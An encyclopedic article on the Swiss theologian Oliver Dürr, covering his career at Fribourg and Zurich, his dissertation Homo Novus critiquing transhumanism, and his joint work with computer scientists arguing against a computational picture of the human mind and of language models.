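# Oliver Dürr: Swiss theologian of technology at Fribourg and Zurich

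## Studies, posts and institutes

Oliver Dürr, born in Biel in 1993, is a Swiss theologian and historian who studies how technology changes the way people understand themselves. He has directed the Center for Faith and Society at the University of Fribourg since May 2024. At the University of Zurich he is working on a habilitation, the postdoctoral qualification that traditionally leads to a professorship in German-speaking universities. Much of his writing concerns artificial intelligence, and he has brought the subject to a wider public with a documentary, *The End of Humanity*.

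Dürr describes his main field as theology of technology (*Techniktheologie*), the theological study of what technology is and what it can and cannot do for people. It draws on two older branches of Christian thought. Theological anthropology is the study of what a human being is, and eschatology is the teaching about the final destiny of people and the world, including the resurrection of the dead. Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as illness, ageing and death, connects both to technology. Someone who expects engineers to abolish death holds a hope that Christians have traditionally placed in God, and Dürr wrote his dissertation about the encounter between transhumanist and Christian hope.

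### Degrees, dissertation and prize

All of Dürr's degrees come from Fribourg. According to the University of Fribourg's profile *Dr. Oliver Dürr*, he completed a bachelor's degree in theology, with a minor in history, in 2016, a Master of Theology in 2018, a doctorate in theology in 2021 and a Master of Arts in historical sciences in 2024. *Dürr, Oliver 1993-*, an entry in RelBib, a bibliography for the study of religion, also lists Bern as a place of study. He may have taken courses there, but the Fribourg profile lists no Bern degree.

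Dürr finished his history master's last because he did it alongside everything else. An older version of the University of Fribourg's *Dr. Oliver Dürr* lists the course, which focused on the modern period, as starting in 2016, so it took him eight years and he finished it three years after his doctorate. The same CV lists two online certificates in music production from Dubspot, earned between 2014 and 2016, one of them for the program Ableton Live. Such training is unusual for a theologian, but Dürr later directed a film.

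None of these degrees is in philosophy or computer science, though Dürr writes a good deal about how AI systems work and about philosophical questions, such as what meaning is and whether a mind resembles a program. He has some training in philosophy, since theology students at a Catholic faculty such as Fribourg's study it as part of their course, but he comes to these questions as a theologian and historian.

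The themes of his later work appear early. RelBib lists his master's thesis as *Versuch einer Anthropologie der Auferstehung* ("attempt at an anthropology of resurrection"), a title that already links what human beings are to what will become of them. He then worked on his doctorate from 2018 to 2021 at the chair of Barbara Hallensleben, Fribourg's professor of dogmatics and the theology of ecumenism. Dogmatics is the systematic account of Christian doctrine, and ecumenism is the effort to bring the separated churches closer together.

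According to its subtitle, the dissertation, *Homo Novus* (Latin for "new human"), studied the "eschatological transformation" of humanity in the age of transhumanism. It earned a *summa cum laude* with a 6.0, the highest mark on the Swiss scale, as his Master of Theology had done. Aschendorff in Münster published it as a book the same year with a different subtitle.

It also won him the Franz Josef II of Liechtenstein Prize for 2021. According to the university's call for entries, *Franz Josef II von Liechtenstein-Preis 2021* (2021), the prize was worth 10,000 Swiss francs and was for scholarly work finished in the two years before the award. Only Fribourg's professors and advanced academic staff could apply, and work on the Christian view of the world and of the human being had priority. The ceremony was set for 15 November 2021, during the Dies academicus, the university's annual celebration.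 The prize was internal and its terms suited Dürr's subject unusually well, so it is good evidence of how Fribourg regarded the dissertation but weaker evidence of how the wider discipline received it.

Dürr's interests, as listed by the University of Fribourg, also include the Russian religious philosophers of the "Silver Age", the decades around 1900: Nikolai Fedorov, Vladimir Solovyov and Sergius Bulgakov. The older profile also lists him as a research associate at a Bulgakov research centre. Of the three, Fedorov has the clearest link to transhumanism, since he held that humanity should use science to bring its dead ancestors back to life.

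Other entries are metaphysical. "Participatory metaphysics" is the view that creatures exist by sharing in the being of God. The *analogia entis*, or analogy of being, is the doctrine that the word "being" applies to God and to creatures only in related senses, so that any likeness between them goes with a still greater unlikeness. For someone who thinks along these lines, no description of a human being that leaves out God is complete, and that probably explains some of his dissatisfaction with purely technical accounts of the person. (The urban and cultural history of Florence is on the list too, presumably for the historian in him.)

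### The Center for Faith and Society

The Center for Faith and Society (*Zentrum Glaube & Gesellschaft*) developed at Fribourg's Institute for Ecumenical Studies. It is an academic centre with an openly Christian purpose. Its main public event is a conference called the *Studientage* (study days), the tenth of which was due to run from 13 to 15 June 2024. Two days before it opened, the Swiss Christian news site Livenet published an interview with Dürr, *Das Evangelium in die Gesellschaft tragen* (2024). Its title, "carrying the gospel into society", fairly describes the Center's purpose.

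Dürr started from the fact that far more people now leave the Swiss churches than join them, although the free churches, which stand outside the established ones, are doing better. He wanted to use the study days to look for new ways to live and communicate the Christian message. He thought culture, art and creativity had to play a part, since many people would never think of going to a church. Several of the main speakers had come to faith through Christianity's cultural achievements.

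He also thought that churches had lasted two thousand years through a mixture of institutions and charismatic new beginnings. In his view, life comes first and people then have to give it a form to preserve it, but the form that stabilises a movement also makes it rigid. For the present, he emphasised liveliness.

In the interview, Dürr also said that AI, along with wars, was among the things unsettling people. He had noticed that as technical possibilities grow, people put more trust in technology, and so in human powers, while their deepest problems stay unsolved. He did not want to belittle the technical achievements, but he thought the church could add hope, which he called "our resource". This is a thin argument about technology, though he meant it only as a few remarks before a church conference. It still shows that his academic interest in AI and his work for the Center belong to one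 project, based on his view that people are putting a kind of hope in machines that machines cannot fulfil.

Dürr worked his way up at the Center. RelBib lists him as an administrative employee there in 2020, when he was also active in pastoral ministry at Jahu, a church community in Biel. He worked as a research associate during his doctorate, and afterward held that position alongside a postdoctoral one in Zurich. The University of Fribourg's directory entry, *Oliver Jonas Dürr*, dates from this stage and is long out of date. It still gives his title as "Dr. des.", the provisional title for someone who has passed the doctorate but has yet to complete the formalities. In the autumn of 2021 he taught Fribourg's main lecture course in dogmatics, on "being church in the ruins of the church".

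He became director of the Center at the beginning of May 2024, succeeding his father, Walter Dürr. The University of Fribourg's *Dr. Walter Dürr* lists the elder Dürr as director from 2014 to 2024. Walter Dürr came to the Center from church work. He led the Swiss branch of the missionary organisation Youth with a Mission for ten years and has directed Jahu since 1994. He completed a doctorate in practical theology in 2004, with a dissertation on how a Christian community balances gathering its members and sending them out.

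He stayed on after the handover as co-director. Oliver Dürr told Livenet that he saw the succession as a great responsibility, and that they were lucky not to need a hard break, since the earlier leaders were still around and had already shaped the Center's vision with him. The change of leadership is therefore likely to bring continuity. The Center already had its Christian purpose before Dürr took over, and he accepted it willingly.

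### Digital Religion(s) in Zurich

Dürr's second academic base is Digital Religion(s), one of the University of Zurich's research priority programmes, which are large, long-running projects that involve several faculties. According to the university's *Digital Religion(s)*, the programme began in January 2021 and lasts twelve years, so it should run until the end of 2032. The Faculty of Theology and the Study of Religion leads it, and the faculties of arts and social sciences, of law, and of business, economics and informatics take part. Thomas Schlag, a practical theologian, heads the programme, and Beth Singler, an anthropologist who works on religion and AI, is its co-lead.

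The programme studies how digitalisation affects religious people, religious institutions and society. Much of the research concerns everyday life, including online mourning, pastoral care through a screen, religious networks that mix physical and digital meetings, and the spread of hate speech. According to its own presentation, *Digital Religion(s) (EN subtitles)*, the programme also includes legal and ethical questions about transhumanism and AI, which it approaches from religious values and theological interpretations of human life. The second phase, from 2025 to 2028, focuses more on AI.

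Dürr belongs to project A2, "Beyond Nature and Technology: Theological Anthropology in the Context of Digitization". Its principal investigator is Matthias Wüthrich of the University of Zurich's Institute for Hermeneutics and Philosophy of Religion, according to the university's *Matthias Wüthrich, Prof. Dr*.

According to the University of Zurich's *Beyond Nature and Technology. Theological Anthropology in the Context of Digitization*, which sets out the reasoning behind the project, work on AI and robotics, together with transhumanist thought, has produced pictures of the human being that blur the line between human and machine. These pictures treat nature, people and technology mainly in terms of science and information theory. Anyone who accepts them may come to see the experience of having a body and being alive as an illusory by-product of what science can measure and model and engineers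 can reproduce.

An engineer can describe pain, for example, as a signal that reports damage and triggers a response, and can build a robot with such a signal. The project starts from the concern that people will then take the signal for the whole of pain and dismiss the hurting as a side effect. Its first task is to investigate these "digital anthropologies", mainly with hermeneutic methods, which means interpreting texts and the assumptions behind them. The project description presents the reduction of lived experience as a danger before the investigation has begun. Defenders of the computational view would want an argument for this, and Dürr has tried to supply one in joint work on what he and his colleagues call "computer anthropology", the understanding of human beings on the model of a computer.

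He has been working on the habilitation within Digital Religion(s) since 2023. It appears to be unfinished, because the University of Zurich's staff page *Oliver Dürr, Dr* still listed him in August 2026 as a *Habilitand*, someone working towards the qualification. Three years is not long for a habilitation, and he also runs a centre in another city.

It is less clear whether he still has the postdoctoral job. In May 2025 he was a postdoc on "Beyond Nature and Technology", according to the University of Zurich's programme page *Oliver Dürr, Dr*. The staff page of August 2026 lists only *Habilitand* and his office address in Fribourg. The job may have ended while the habilitation continues, or the two pages may come from different offices of the university.

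### Oxford, Yale and other affiliations

Dürr also has ties to two universities abroad. At Oxford he is a Senior Fellow of the McDonald Centre, which works on theology, ethics and public life, and he also belongs to an Oxford collaboration on theology and artificial intelligence. According to the centre's biography, he is a theologian, historian, book author, film director and podcaster who took both degrees with highest honours. The biography is undated, but it lists him as director in Fribourg, so it must date from May 2024 or later.

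He has also been a Pedagogy Fellow at the Yale Center for Faith and Culture, in the project "Pedagogy of Christ & Being Human". He held that fellowship by 2024, but the University of Fribourg gives no dates for it, so it may have ended. Such fellowships normally attach a scholar to a centre without employing them. They suggest that people in Oxford and New Haven are interested in his work, but his office and main responsibilities are in Fribourg.

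Dürr has moved from postdoctoral fellow to board member at the Collegium Emmaus. His older Fribourg profile lists him in a university working group on gender in religious studies, but the newer one does not.

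## Homo Novus and the critique of transhumanism

Dürr's longest work is his dissertation, *Homo Novus* (Dürr, 2021), which is 559 pages long and free to download. In it, he argues that transhumanism confronts Christians with the question of whether anything can save finite beings from suffering, illness and death. Transhumanists answer that science, medicine and technology can. Dürr thinks they are wrong, and that Christian theology has a better answer if theologians work it out properly.

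In ancient Rome a *homo novus* was a politician without distinguished ancestors who rose to high office through his own achievements and hard work. Dürr compares him to transhumanists, who hope for a new humanity that owes everything to its own efforts and nothing to God. His book has eleven chapters in three parts. He begins by defining transhumanism and comparing its hopes with Christian ones, then examines its assumptions about technology, human beings and politics, and finally sets out his alternative.

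Dürr opens with E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman* (1816). A student called Nathanael looks through a pocket telescope at his professor's daughter, Olimpia, and falls in love with her. She is a mechanical doll that can only sigh "Ach, ach!", and he imagines the rest. After learning the truth, he happens to look through the same telescope at his fiancée, Clara, mistakes her for a wooden doll and tries to throw her off a tower. Dürr takes the story as a lesson in how technology changes the way people see, since someone who has learned to see a machine as a person may end up seeing people as machines.

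This is why he writes so much about imagination, by which he means people's half-conscious sense of what is plausible. He admits that few people call themselves transhumanists, but he thinks many share the movement's assumptions without having chosen them. This makes his criticism very broad, though he limits it to materialist transhumanism, which recognises nothing beyond the physical world.

### The transhumanist case

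Dürr quotes his opponents at length. Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others founded in 1998 under another name, hopes to overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and humanity's confinement to the Earth. The signatories of its declaration also accept that new technologies could destroy most of what people value, and they want respect for individual rights and concern for all sentient beings, including animals and any future artificial minds.

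Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity, such as healthy lifespan, thinking or feeling, far beyond what any human could reach today without new technology. Someone in full health at two hundred would therefore qualify, even if nothing else about them had changed.

Fereidoun Esfandiary (died 2000), a futurist who renamed himself FM-2030, made a more passionate case, arguing that nobody chooses their own body, brain or lifespan and that political freedom means little to a dying patient. He called death "Zero freedom". In 1989 he predicted that anyone still alive in 2030 would be able to live indefinitely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil regards death at any age as a calamity and wants to break it down into smaller problems that medicine and engineering can solve one by one.

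Dürr thinks these writers are asking the right question. Christians believe that God loves this world and will save it, bodies included, but in his view many theologians have neglected this belief. Some have moved salvation so far into the next world that it has little to do with this one. Others offer little beyond what secular people already hope for. He admits that Christian hope can look abstract and thin next to the concrete promises of transhumanists.

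### Information and control

Dürr rejects the picture of the human being behind transhumanist hopes, and he traces its history. Ancient and medieval thinkers understood the human body as a living body with a soul. Modern thinkers came to see it as a machine and, in the age of computers, as an organised collection of information. If a person is a pattern of information, the material matters little, and the same pattern could run on silicon. Many transhumanists also believe that evolution is moving towards ever greater intelligence. On this view, human beings are one stage of the process, and something more efficient will replace them.

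This leads Dürr to his central thesis that anyone who thinks transhumanism through to the end must arrive at a nihilistic posthumanism. He uses "nihilism" to mean that transhumanists are ready to give up what exists now for something in the future, not that they have no values.

He also finds two contradictions in the transhumanist programme. Transhumanists want individuals to be free to redesign themselves. But to guarantee anyone's survival, someone would have to control everything that might kill them, including other people, and the individual would lose that freedom. The second contradiction concerns free will. Transhumanists want people to take charge of evolution, yet describe them as products of evolution, which laws and chance explain completely.

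The argument about control works against guaranteed immortality but not against more modest aims. Medicine and hygiene have added decades to the average life without total control over anybody, and a person can want another fifty years without demanding certainty. The argument about free will rests on a view that many philosophers, the compatibilists, reject. They hold that people act freely when they act on their own reasons, whatever physical causes lie behind those reasons. A compatibilist can believe both that evolution produced her and that she freely decides what to do. So the "must" in Dürr's thesis is too strong, though he has evidence of a tendency, since Kurzweil openly looks forward to leaving biology behind.

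### The inheritance of eugenics

Dürr also connects today's transhumanists with the history of "positive eugenics", which tried to improve human heredity, and he insists that the history of eugenics is much longer than the Nazi period. One of its advocates, the biologist Julian Huxley, gave modern transhumanism its name. Huxley hoped that a eugenic policy would raise the whole level of human capacities, and expected that people would come to see political or theological obstruction of it as immoral.

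Contemporary transhumanists generally distance themselves from that past. Those who still favour genetic improvement want to leave the choice to individuals, a position philosophers call liberal eugenics. Dürr doubts that this makes enough of a difference. Someone first has to decide what counts as an improvement, and he expects that a group of experts will end up deciding for everyone else. He accuses transhumanists of political naivety, technocratic overconfidence and a poor sense of history, but not of bad motives.

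Anders Sandberg, another founder of Humanity+, answers part of this by pairing the right to change one's own body with a right to refuse any change. This meets much of the historical charge, because the worst crimes of eugenics, forced sterilisation and murder, were coercive. Dürr replies that such an individual right will prove illusory once a whole society adopts a technology. He has a point about the pressure, since a worker whose colleagues all take a drug for concentration isn't quite free to do without it. But employment law and health policy can relieve much of this pressure, and it is still very different from breeding people.

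Dürr hasn't softened his view since. *Publikationsliste* (Dürr, 2024) lists a 2022 magazine essay on the dark sides of human improvement and a 2023 essay in English, *Transhumanism: Eugenics for the Digital Age*. One of the two main theses of *Transhumanismus* (Dürr, 2023), his book for general readers, is that transhumanists cannot successfully separate themselves from this inheritance. The history gives good reason to be careful, but it doesn't make an idea false or settle whether a particular treatment is wrong.

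### What "Vollendlichkeit" means

Dürr changes *Unendlichkeit*, the German word for infinity, to *Vollendlichkeit*, which combines *Vollendung* (fulfilment or completion) with *Endlichkeit* (finitude). In his English abstract, he translates it as "perfected finitude".

According to Dürr, transhumanists want to increase finite things such as lifespan, intelligence and control without limit, while Christians hope that God will bring finite creatures to completion as finite creatures. On this view, living forever would not in itself complete a person, just as playing a melody forever would not complete the melody (the comparison is not Dürr's).

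This hope depends on the bodily resurrection of Jesus. Dürr points out that the empty tomb stands in the same world as the cross, and concludes that God will transform the material world rather than discard it. He had prepared for this conclusion in *Auferstehung des Fleisches* ("resurrection of the flesh", 2020), which, according to its subtitle, outlines an embodied anthropology. *Homo Novus* refers to that book for the belief that creation, though limited and fragmentary, has a future in God.

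Christians have their own idea of going beyond the human. Dante coined the verb *trasumanar* in the *Paradiso* for what happened to him as he rose towards God, and Dürr traces the word "transhumanism" back to it. For Dante, people become divine by God's grace and by sharing in God's life. Huxley made humanity alone responsible for perfecting the world, but kept some spiritual feeling about it. Dürr thinks Esfandiary kept hardly anything except the horror of death and the need to fight it.

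The idea of sharing in God's life also shapes what Dürr says about technology. In his view, God and human beings don't compete, so God doesn't have to do less when people do more. People may be most active where God is acting. This leaves room for human work, and Dürr wants Christians to help shape the world, including by technical means, through actions that are signs of the world God will complete. A cure for a disease could be such a sign, but people should not mistake it for the completion.

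### A drug against ageing

Very little in Dürr's argument would count against taking a drug that slowed ageing and gave people fifty more healthy years. He wants Christians to care about bodies and suffering, and he notes that transhumanists want more years of health, not a longer decline. People could also take the drug without believing that a person is information.

He objects to what people might come to believe about the drug. If they agreed with Esfandiary that all ageing is undignified, they might look down on those who aged anyway, or on their own bodies. They might also mistake the drug for the beginning of an escape from death. Someone who never aged but had a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fatal accident each year would still die, after about a thousand years on average. Removing all remaining risks would require the total control that worries Dürr.

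Dürr's objections apply much sooner to mind uploading, which means transferring a person's mental pattern to a computer. Uploading only makes sense if a person is a pattern of information. If that is false, the computer holds a copy at best and the person still dies. The philosopher Eric Steinhart calls uploading "a secular model of the resurrection" and thinks it replaces a religious mystery with something science can make intelligible. In their research on computer anthropology, Dürr and his colleagues have since examined the claim that a person is a pattern of information.

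A secular reader can agree with much of Dürr's critique. She can share his sympathy with people who don't want to die, doubt that a mind is a program, worry about who will set the standards for improvement, and agree that a longer life isn't automatically a better one. She can also accept that science doesn't describe everything that matters, a view Dürr attributes to non-religious philosophers as well as Christians. But to believe that God will raise the dead, she would have to accept a large part of Christianity.

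Even if technology can't save finite beings, it doesn't follow that God will. Perhaps nothing will, and people have to make the best of mortal lives, as Epicurus thought and many humanists still think. Dürr presents a choice between transhumanist nihilism and Christian "anti-nihilism", which leaves very little room for this third position. He comes close to discussing it in a footnote on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who opposed liberal eugenics without appealing to religion. Dürr doubts that reason and human rights are enough to keep people committed to moral judgements. A secular humanist could share that doubt and still see no reason to believe in God.

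Dürr takes the dispute into metaphysics partly because he finds the ethical debate unhelpful. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, concluded that nobody had produced a strong ethical argument against technical enhancement. The usual objections concern side effects, which are hard to predict and which societies may be able to prevent or limit. Dürr accepts this as sound ethics but finds it unsatisfying. However, a regulator deciding on the ageing drug would get more help from the side effects Grunwald discusses than from a doctrine of creation.

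### Fedorov, COVID-19 and the book for general readers

In 2021 Dürr also published an article on the Russian philosopher Fedorov and transhumanism. In the subtitle he calls Fedorov a "source of inspiration and criticism", and Fedorov can be both. Much like the transhumanists, he refused to accept death as natural, and he made its defeat a common task for all humanity. But he also thought it unjust for the living to enjoy progress that their dead parents' sacrifices had made possible. By that standard transhumanists hope for too little, because an anti-ageing drug does nothing for people who have already died.

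Fedorov and Dürr share the Christian hope for the resurrection of all the dead. But Fedorov wanted people to carry it out by technical means, whereas Dürr leaves it to God in *Homo Novus*, so his criticism would apply to Fedorov's project too.

Dürr (2021) takes a harsher tone in *They shout, "Peace! Peace!", But There Is no Peace*, his article on transhumanism during the pandemic. He argues that transhumanists blur the difference between the digital and the human, and so underestimate human beings and overestimate future technology. He calls the search for immortality a modern form of the sin of human overreach and self-aggrandisement. He describes this as a philosophical criticism, which is odd, since sin is an offence against God. Readers who don't believe in God can accept a charge of overconfidence but not one of sin. The charge of sin is also more personal than the charge of naivety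 he makes in *Homo Novus*.

The 2023 book, *Transhumanismus – Traum oder Alptraum?* ("dream or nightmare?"), is much shorter and easier to read. Dürr begins with Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. He also makes it much clearer that he isn't against technology. One heading translates as "Progress? Yes, please! Transhumanism? No, thanks!" Dürr sees transhumanism as only one interpretation of scientific progress, which people can reject while welcoming the progress. His example of good design is the smartphone settings that let people choose when their phone may disturb them. The example is small, but engineers can use it, and *Homo Novus* has too few like it.

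### Reviewers and opponents

The reviews appeared mostly in German-language theological and church journals. Pachta-Reyhofen's *Oliver Dürrs christliche Kritik am Transhumanismus* (2023) discussed both books on transhumanism in the Catholic journal *Communio*. Its online headline sums up *Vollendlichkeit* as the idea that finitude is the place of fulfilment, not a springboard. Dittrich's review of the dissertation, *Oliver Dürr, Homo Novus* (2023), appeared in the *Zeitschrift für Theologie und Philosophie*, which had published Dürr's pandemic article. According to Dürr, Enrico Grube reviewed the dissertation in 2022 for a Swiss journal of religious and cultural history, in a volume that also contains an essay by Dürr. Joachim Negel, who reviewed the 2020 book on resurrection, had sat on the jury for Dürr's doctorate. Such overlaps are normal in a small field, but they mean that the reviews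 provide little evidence of how the argument is received outside it.

The best thing about *Homo Novus* is its comparison of two promises of salvation, which shows how much each depends on beliefs about what a human being is. But the book is repetitive, with the same lines by Esfandiary on the indignity of ageing appearing three times in the first 104 pages. It also gives the Christian idea of the person less attention than it needs, considering how much depends on it.

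Dürr quotes some transhumanist replies to this kind of criticism. The philosopher Russell Blackford argues that transhumanism is not a religion because most transhumanists have a purely secular view of the world. Dürr avoids this objection by using the Latin word *religio*, which he defines as a worldview that contains an element of belief and leads to a programme for shaping the world. Communism also fits that definition, and applying the label to transhumanism does not show that transhumanists are mistaken.

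Kurzweil rejects the complaint that a material world has no room for transcendence. He writes that matter evolves and that "each stage transcends the stage before it". Dürr objects that Christians use the word for God, who is the source of the world and not its next stage. Dürr is right about the Christian usage, but Kurzweil never promised transcendence in that sense.

In October 2023 Dürr debated Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher sympathetic to transhumanism. The University of Fribourg advertised the event under the title of Esfandiary's 1989 book (*Are you transhuman?*, 2023). In *Der neue Mensch Revisited*, Sorgner (2023) describes how critical posthumanists object to the traditional Western image of the human being. They argue that it divides people into an immaterial reason and a material body, and that this division goes along with discrimination. The objection largely doesn't apply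 to Dürr, because he also rejects the division and expects God to raise the body. He is more open to posthumanist criticism where he separates human beings from other animals. He quotes with approval the philosopher Hedwig Conrad-Martius, who saw an abyss between human feelings such as love and grief and mere animal drives.

Some of Dürr's most interesting opponents are Christians. Benedikt Paul Göcke defends a "moderate transhumanism" that welcomes technical improvements to body and mind as long as people remain free moral agents. Dürr mentions him but leaves Christian transhumanists out of his criticism, which he aims at materialists. He and Göcke could probably agree on the ageing drug. A Christian could accept much of Dürr's argument and still want many of the treatments that transhumanists hope for.

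## Joint research on AI and the image of the human

Dürr's case against mind uploading depends on the claim that a person is not a pattern of information. From about 2022 he worked on that claim with computer scientists, philosophers and other theologians. He also turned his attention from transhumanists to the much larger group of people who think of the human mind as a kind of computer.

### Contesting Computer Anthropologies

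Dürr heads a research network called Contesting Computer Anthropologies, according to the McDonald Centre. In *Contesting Computer-Anthropologies*, Grey, Dürr and Segessenmann set out the network's hypothesis that the rise of AI has led people to model human beings on computers. It holds that people come to see themselves as information processors and measure their intelligence against a machine's. They also describe machines in human terms, so the difference seems to shrink from both sides. Someone who says he has no bandwidth for a conversation is describing himself a little like a computer, though usually without harm.

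According to the University of Fribourg's *Contesting Computer-Anthropologies*, the members planned first to investigate the concepts and history behind the computer picture of the human being. They would then work out other accounts and their practical consequences, and finally take the results to the public through journalism, podcasts, films and school projects. Grey and colleagues already called the computer picture "impoverished" in their summary, so they had judged it before investigating it, as in the Zurich project.

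Carmody Grey, a Catholic theologian then at Durham, ran the network with Dürr and Jan Segessenmann. She has written about ecology and about what people mean by "science". Segessenmann brought technical knowledge that Dürr lacks. He works on the theory of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data). His doctoral project examines the analogy between human and machine intelligence.

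The advisory board included Thilo Stadelmann, who heads the Centre for Artificial Intelligence at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, and Andrew Davison, who worked on theology and the natural sciences at Cambridge. Both co-wrote a long paper on AI with Dürr. Sarah Spiekermann, who heads an institute for information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, contributed a survey. Göcke, the defender of "moderate transhumanism", was also on the board and was likely to disagree with Dürr.

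The Renaissance Foundation in Switzerland financed the initiative. WU Vienna's *Initiative Contesting Computer Anthropology* dates the project from April 2022 to January 2025 and lists it as finished, so at least the Vienna part has ended.

In September 2024 the journal *Philosophy, Theology and the Sciences* published an issue on the network's theme. Davison, Dürr and Grey (2024) introduced it with a three-page editorial, *Contesting Computer Anthropologies*. Segessenmann and Paula Bleckmann wrote about how computing lessons can challenge or reinforce the computer picture of the human. Dürr wrote an article with the psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs and the surgeon Oskar Aszmann about prostheses and the limits of turning people into cyborgs.

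### An introduction to deep learning

*Assessing deep learning* (Segessenmann, Stadelmann, Davison and Dürr, 2023) explains AI to scholars in the humanities and proposes a programme of work for them. Segessenmann drafted the introduction and the technical part, and Dürr drafted the philosophical part and the conclusion. All four report that they received no funding for the paper. The text dates from November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, but the journal later put it in its 2025 volume (Segessenmann, 2025, *Publications*).

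The technical part starts with the example of recognizing handwritten digits. An image of 28 by 28 pixels gives the network 784 numbers, one for the shade of each pixel. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a kind of threshold. After several such layers, the network outputs the probability that the image shows each digit from 0 to 9.

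At first the weights are random, so the network's answers are too. The training program compares each answer with the right one, computes a penalty for the difference, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the penalty. After many examples the network reads digits well, though nobody has written down a rule for what a 7 looks like.

A large enough network of this kind can in theory approximate any relation between inputs and outputs, but in practice it always makes some errors. The inputs may not contain the information needed, as when a network has only a patient's shoe size from which to predict his time in intensive care. The network may be too simple to fit the pattern, just as a straight line can't fit a wave. Or the training examples may not represent the cases it is later used on.

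A language model applies the same method to text. It breaks the text into words and parts of words, turns each into a point in a space of many dimensions, and computes a probability for every possible next piece. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, also computes how relevant each word is to the others. The paper's example is "The book does not fit into the suitcase, because it is too big". Grammar alone doesn't determine whether "it" refers to the book or the suitcase, but a transformer can connect "it" with "book" and continue the text accordingly.

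Segessenmann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could not explain why an image model called Noisy Student did well on new images. The model had 480 million adjustable weights and only 1.2 million labelled training images, though it also learned from about 300 million unlabelled ones. In theory, a model with so many weights might have memorised its training images and failed on others.

It is also puzzling that training works at all, given so many possible inputs. Even a tiny image of 5 by 5 pixels in ten shades has 10<sup>25</sup> possible versions, far more than any training set could cover. One suggestion is that meaningful images fill only a small region of the space of possible images, much as people live in three dimensions but mostly move on the Earth's surface.

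This was a good introduction in 2023, but it explains only learning from examples with known answers. It mentions in passing that engineers had recently begun to use reinforcement learning for chatbots, which means rewarding a model for good results. The gap matters for the philosophy because such training has since become much more important, and a model that has gone through it no longer simply continues a text as people on the internet would have done. Dürr's later description of chatbots in terms of word statistics therefore fits current models less well.

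### The case against the computer picture

Dürr and his co-authors begin the philosophical part with language. Control engineers have long said that a controller "seeks" a target value, and nobody took them literally. With AI it is harder to tell who is speaking literally. When people hear that a program "learns", they may expect it to cope with new surroundings as a person would, and when they hear that it is "biased", they may suspect bad intentions. Dürr and his co-authors think both words refer to real technical problems, which people would understand better without the human associations.

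They then argue against the computer picture itself. One objection comes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who thinks it is a mistake to say that brains, rather than whole people, see, think and know things. Saying so treats the brain as a little person in the head, and someone would then have to explain how the little person sees.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a theorist can replace the little person with a team of simpler ones, and those with simpler ones still, until each job is so simple that a machine could do it. Kenny's warning is useful against careless talk about brains, but it doesn't show that a whole machine couldn't know anything.

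They take another objection from the philosopher Peter Janich, who argues that an anatomist could study skeletons without having one, but a physiologist who studies sight must already know from everyday life what seeing is. They conclude that, if Janich is right, a purely formal explanation of the mind must fail because it has to presuppose part of what it should explain. This doesn't follow, because Janich shows only where the physiologist has to start, not that nobody can get from there to an explanation.

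They worry most about dehumanisation. If people are nothing but computation, a machine could in principle replace any of them, and it is hard to explain why people have dignity and rights that machines lack. They therefore argue that even someone who finds the computer picture plausible should not accept it until the evidence is overwhelming. This is sensible advice about risk, because those who treated people as programmable machines have done great harm, but it isn't evidence that the picture is false. Its defenders can also base human dignity on the fact that people suffer, love and make plans, whatever enables them to do so.

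The paper also argues that only living things have problems they want to solve, and that worrying about sentient AI distracts people from the real danger of powerful but mindless technology. Even if AI systems feel nothing, one could still be dangerous if it pursued a harmful goal, just as a chess program pursues checkmate quite effectively without wanting anything in the biological sense.

Most of their questions for the humanities are open. They ask what goes wrong when people treat a machine as someone rather than something, whether officials should act on results nobody can explain when other people's freedom is at stake, and who decides which values designers build into a system, and by what right.

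Deep learning had predicted the shapes of most known proteins from the sequences of their building blocks, but biologists still knew little about why a given sequence folds as it does. The most interesting question is whether researchers will stop trying to find out, since they no longer need the answer for practical purposes, and whether funders will stop paying them to try. That would be a problem whether or not machines think.

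In the conclusion, Dürr and his co-authors suggest calling the technology "extended intelligence" to keep attention on people and machines working together. The name is a better fit for a chatbot that someone consults than for software that works for hours on its own.

### Can a machine mean "I'm hungry"?

Dürr, Segessenmann and Steinmann (2023), in *Meaning, Form and the Limits of Natural Language Processing*, asked whether AI systems have language in the way people do. Jan Juhani Steinmann works on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

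1. There are two rival theories of language. On an informational theory, language is a matter of processing information. On a "holistic-enactivist" theory, it belongs to the life of embodied beings who act in a shared world.
2. The holistic-enactivist theory is the better one.
3. On that theory, the human capacity for language rests on features of human life that go beyond handling words.
4. Large language models lack these features, so there is currently no reason to think that they have a capacity for language comparable to a human's.
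5. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has proposed a machine that would also sense the world and act in it. It would still lack essential features, so it would not be a significant step towards human language.

The longer paper explains these features using the example of hunger. Suppose a child says "I'm hungry." Her body needs food, she feels that need, and she wants someone to feed her. Her father understands her partly because he has been hungry himself. A language model can put the same sentence in the right place in a story and add that the girl skipped breakfast, but it has no body that needs food.

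Such a system might learn to find the fridge if it had a camera and a robot arm. On the enactivist view, it still wouldn't feel hunger, because nothing would be at stake for it. Segessenmann and colleagues compare a simulated body to simulated rain, which isn't wet.

The conclusion follows if the holistic-enactivist theory is true, so the dispute is about the theory. Dürr and colleagues recognise this and end by calling for dialogue between the two camps and more research, including empirical research.

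It is less clear what experiments could contribute, because the conclusion could mean either that models use language less well than people do or that they don't understand what they write. The first claim was arguable in October 2023 but is no longer true of most written tasks. Dürr mostly seems to intend the second, which no test score can settle, and on that reading the progress since 2023 doesn't refute him.

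The longer paper is inconsistent on this point. The part Segessenmann drafted treats whether a transformer understands language as "a matter of interpretation", while the part Dürr drafted states as fact that such systems "do not understand anything". Dürr compares them to a bus timetable, which contains the departure times without knowing them. This comparison is not enough to show that a language model doesn't understand the timetable, because the model can often tell a passenger who has missed the last bus how else to get home, which a timetable can't do.

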